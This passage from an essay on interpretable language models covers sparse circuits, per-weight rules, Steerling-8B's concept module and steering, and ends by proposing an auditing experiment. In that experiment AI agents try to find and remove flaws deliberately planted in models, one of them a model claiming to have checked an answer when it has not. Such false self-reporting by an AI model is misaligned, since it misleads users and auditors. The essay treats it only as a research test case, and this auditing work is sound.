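An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.10, and a nested list with two in ten gives 0.20, so the model gets both right. If a comment before the flat list adds two tokens, one of them an unmatched opening bracket, the average rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model wrongly closes two brackets. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average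 falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then caused them in the full model. Nobody had planted this flaw, and the researchers could confirm it by changing the input. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so studying the sparse model revealed a weakness in dense models that nobody had analyzed.

The experiment had no control arm. Another researcher could have spent the same day trying odd inputs on the dense model, and long lists are a natural input to try. Comparing how many different errors each researcher found would show whether the circuit saved any work. The prediction is good evidence that the researchers understood this circuit, but it comes from one simple task in a small model.

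### Bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and have not yet managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention or neuron layer. The training penalised inaccurate translations. It also penalised any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed models, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest.

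An analyst can then choose a channel in the sparse model, decide how it should change, and translate the change into the dense model. If the channel's activation is *a* and its value in the opposite case is *a*′, the dense model's activations change by

Δ = *s* (*a*′ − *a*) *b*,

where *b* is the bridge's direction for that channel and *s* is a strength from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed the channel for the type of quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In another test, they made the model treat "return True" more like "while True", and it became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

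These edits show that the bridge transfers some of the meaning of a channel. An analyst could also steer the dense model without a sparse model, using the difference in mean activations between single-quoted and double-quoted strings. To show that the bridge is worth the extra effort, an experiment would have to compare the two methods and check what else each edit changes.

### Explaining one weight at a time

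Circuit analysis starts from a known task, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a simple role across all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules, as Python functions, for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from".

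The researchers score a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.90. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

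The best of 100 rules may happen to fit the passages it was based on, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each chosen rule on new text. Their strictest test uses ten new samples and requires a reliably high average score.

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
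| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero weights. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many explained weights on the strictest test. The gap between the other two models could partly reflect the difference between Python code and general text. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used other language models to write the rules, but the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

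On the strictest test in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's paper, 85% or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no confirmed rule. The abstract gives a higher range for the share explained, 12% to 31%. The paper also counts the zero weights as understood, which makes the total much higher, but an analyst looking for the cause of an error needs to understand the nonzero weights. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does then. The study shows that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions help anyone find or fix a fault.

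### Steerling-8B and its concepts

Guide Labs worked at a much larger scale but did not try to make every neuron readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that the company trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The researchers want a person to be able to trace any output to words in the prompt, to concepts and to similar training data. Julius Adebayo, who led the heat-map experiments described earlier, supervised the project, and Andreas Madsen was the lead author of the 2021 survey of post-hoc methods.

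Guide Labs had to define the concepts before training. It used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labelled the full training text with these concepts. Nine annotators judged 100 of the concepts, seeing only the most characteristic words of each. In 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called the words incoherent or noisy. In a later blind comparison, people rated the automatically generated concept names about as highly as names written by other people, or higher.

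Steerling has an extra module just before its output. The module splits the final activations into named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model invents for itself, and a remainder. Each token *y* then gets the score

score(*y*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *k*<sub>i</sub>(*K*<sub>i</sub> · *W*<sub>y</sub>) + Σ<sub>j</sub> *u*<sub>j</sub>(*U*<sub>j</sub> · *W*<sub>y</sub>) + remainder.

Here *k*<sub>i</sub> is the activity of named concept *i*, *K*<sub>i</sub> is its direction and *W*<sub>y</sub> is the output direction of the token. The second sum does the same for the unnamed concepts. If the publishing concept has an activity of 0.8 and the dot product of its direction with the output direction of "journal" is 2.5, it adds 2.0 to the score of "journal". By the end of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

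Steerling is a diffusion language model trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text. Training adds three penalties, which apply when the named concepts do not match the labels on the text, when the unnamed concepts fail to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and when the two groups overlap.

### Diagnosis, retrieval and steering

Suppose Steerling keeps recommending one publisher's journals. The analyst ranks the concepts by their contribution to the answer and sees "academic and commercial publishing" near the top. She then uses Integrated Gradients to find the words in the prompt that mattered. This method needs a blank input as a baseline, and mask tokens are a natural choice because Steerling was trained to treat them as missing information.

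She then retrieves the training passages that Steerling represents most similarly to the answer. These may suggest where the habit came from, but similarity does not show that a passage caused the answer. Guide Labs does not claim causation, because estimating influence required too much computation at this scale. Finally, she turns the concept down and runs the prompt again, without retraining the model.

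Subtracting a concept to suppress it can raise the scores of other words. Suppose the publishing concept has a product of +2 with "journal" and −1 with "problem". Subtracting the concept would lower the score of "journal" by 2 but raise the score of "problem" by 1, so the model might start to write about unrelated problems. Steerling subtracts only the positive part, so the score of "problem" doesn't change.

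The loop depends on named concepts contributing much of each prediction, and the published score does not show that they do. The score, called concept contribution, is 0.876 for the main model and 0.893 after training to follow instructions. It is the combined size of the named and unnamed parts divided by the total, which also includes the remainder. If named concepts contributed 1 unit to a token's prediction, unnamed ones 7.8 and the remainder 1.2, the score would be 0.88, but named concepts would account for only a tenth of the prediction.

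A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculation would still be exact, but an analyst reading the label would miss the bias. Overlap between the named and unnamed parts is one warning sign. Guide Labs measures it with a score that should be low, but the score rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. If the two parts overlap, an analyst may turn down a named concept but leave some of the same information in an unnamed one.

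### Steering compared with prompting

The editing test that included a baseline used 72 randomly chosen concepts. Steerling continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it contained the concept and its quality. For the prompting baseline, the company put the concept's name and description before the prompt.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
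|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but damaged the quality enough to score lower overall. Roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, did not become active at any steering strength. Guide Labs blamed the training, which had not included steering. It therefore added short training phases that steered the model at tokens expressing a concept and rewarded it for using related words. In a trial, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mainly by improving quality, and left scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged.

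The final score of 1.148 is close to the 1.156 for prompting, but the two scores come from different versions of the model. The further training improved Steerling in many ways, so the prompting score would probably have improved too. A direct comparison would require a prompting score for the later version.

The harmonic mean in the table is calculated from the average ratings, which can overstate a method's performance. If half of the texts scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text failed on one rating. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, steering scored 0.963. None of these figures can be compared with AxBench scores, because AxBench used a different task and three ratings instead of two.

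The result resembles what Wu and colleagues found with dense models, where prompting also beat steering. Steerling's developers argue that their steering has an advantage because the model itself uses the concept's direction, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. This is plausible, but testing it requires a comparison with an equally capable dense model, steered by the best method for dense models. Like AxBench, the test starts from a concept that the experimenter has already named. It does not measure whether an analyst can find the concept behind a fault, or whether suppressing that concept fixes the fault and leaves neighbouring behaviour intact.

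### What the design costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size that other organisations had trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, and the six averaged 57.8%. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the other four by 8 to 16 points. The company describes Steerling's performance as within about 10% of its peers.

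The gap was wider for the version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, it averaged 33.6%, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average for five other instruction-following models. An organisation would normally deploy this version, so its scores are more relevant.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in training data, computing power and architecture. Guide Labs traced some weaknesses to hiding too many tokens in the later part of training, and to a shortage of mathematics and code in the data. Comparing the model with a dense one trained the same way but without the concept module would separate these causes. Guide Labs trained such pairs at smaller sizes. It reports that adding the module caused a small shift in how performance grew with computing power, and that the penalty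 did not increase with scale. These results are better evidence of a small penalty than the comparison with other companies' models, but they do not extend to 8 billion parameters.

### The missing head-to-head experiment

Other designs make different parts of a language model readable. Backpack language models give each token several "sense" vectors, and PRISM forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes that stand for groups of similar training examples. Madsen and colleagues note that these models are much smaller than Steerling. An architecture can look clear in its design and still not help an analyst, so it would be useful to run the same experiment on all of these models.

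The experiments on weight-sparse models and Steerling did not compare analysts given the readable model with analysts given a dense model and good post-hoc tools. The following design would make that comparison, with the same conditions for a fair test as for image classifiers.

The experimenter trains two language models of about 8 billion parameters, one with a concept module and one without, on the same data with the same computing power. Both should predict one token at a time, because most existing auditing tools assume this.

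She plants 80 different flaws in separate copies of each model. Guide Labs describes its concepts as mostly topics, so half of the flaws should concern a topic in its list, such as favouring one publisher. The other half should concern something else, such as claiming to have checked an answer when the model has not. She mixes the altered examples into a broad late stage of training, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unnaturally clear traces. She then adjusts the amounts until both versions of a flaw appear equally often. She also trains 80 copies of each model without planted flaws.

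**Arms.** AI agents audit every copy in the two arms for its type of model.

| Arm | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dense | Chat, prefilling and text completion |
| B | Dense | As in A, plus a sparse autoencoder, steering and a search of the training data |
| C | With concepts | Chat, prefilling and text completion |
| D | With concepts | As in C, plus concept scores, concept steering and the same search |

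Arm B can search for similar text because this does not require an interpretable model. Arm C tests whether concept training alone makes flaws easier to find by questioning the model. All arms have the same token budget, which includes tool outputs.

**Tasks.** The agent first says whether the model has a flaw and gets one guess at what it is. A grader who does not know which experimental arm the answer came from marks it. The experimenter then reveals the flaw, and the agent tries to remove it. The experimenter measures how often the flaw appears on new prompts, and whether the model's behaviour changes on similar prompts where it should not. The baseline for the repair is simply instructing the model not to misbehave.

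**Sample size.** The main comparison is between B and D. By the usual formula, detecting a difference between agents naming the flaw in 50% of runs in one arm and 65% in the other takes about 167 independent runs per arm. Four runs on each of 80 flawed models give 320 runs per arm, equivalent to about 168 independent runs if the correlation between runs on the same model is 0.3. Adding the sound models brings the total to 2,560 audits for one agent, or 5,120 with a second agent from another company, which is less than half the number in AuditBench's main experiment.

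It is harder to test whether the extra tools help more on one model than on the other. The experimenter would have to compare the gain from A to B with the gain from C to D, and detecting a 15-point difference between those gains takes about twice as many runs. The experimenter could repeat the comparison between B and D with human analysts, but a study with 36 people per arm, each auditing one model, could reliably detect only a difference as large as 50% against 80%.

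If D beats C but not B, the concept tools help analysts who already have a readable model, but the result gives a developer no reason to build such a model. If D beats B, the developer can weigh the extra flaws found against the measured loss of ability. Results on the topic flaws and the other flaws should appear separately, because a win on topic flaws alone would show that the concept list covered the planted flaws, and an auditor of a real model cannot count on that coverage.
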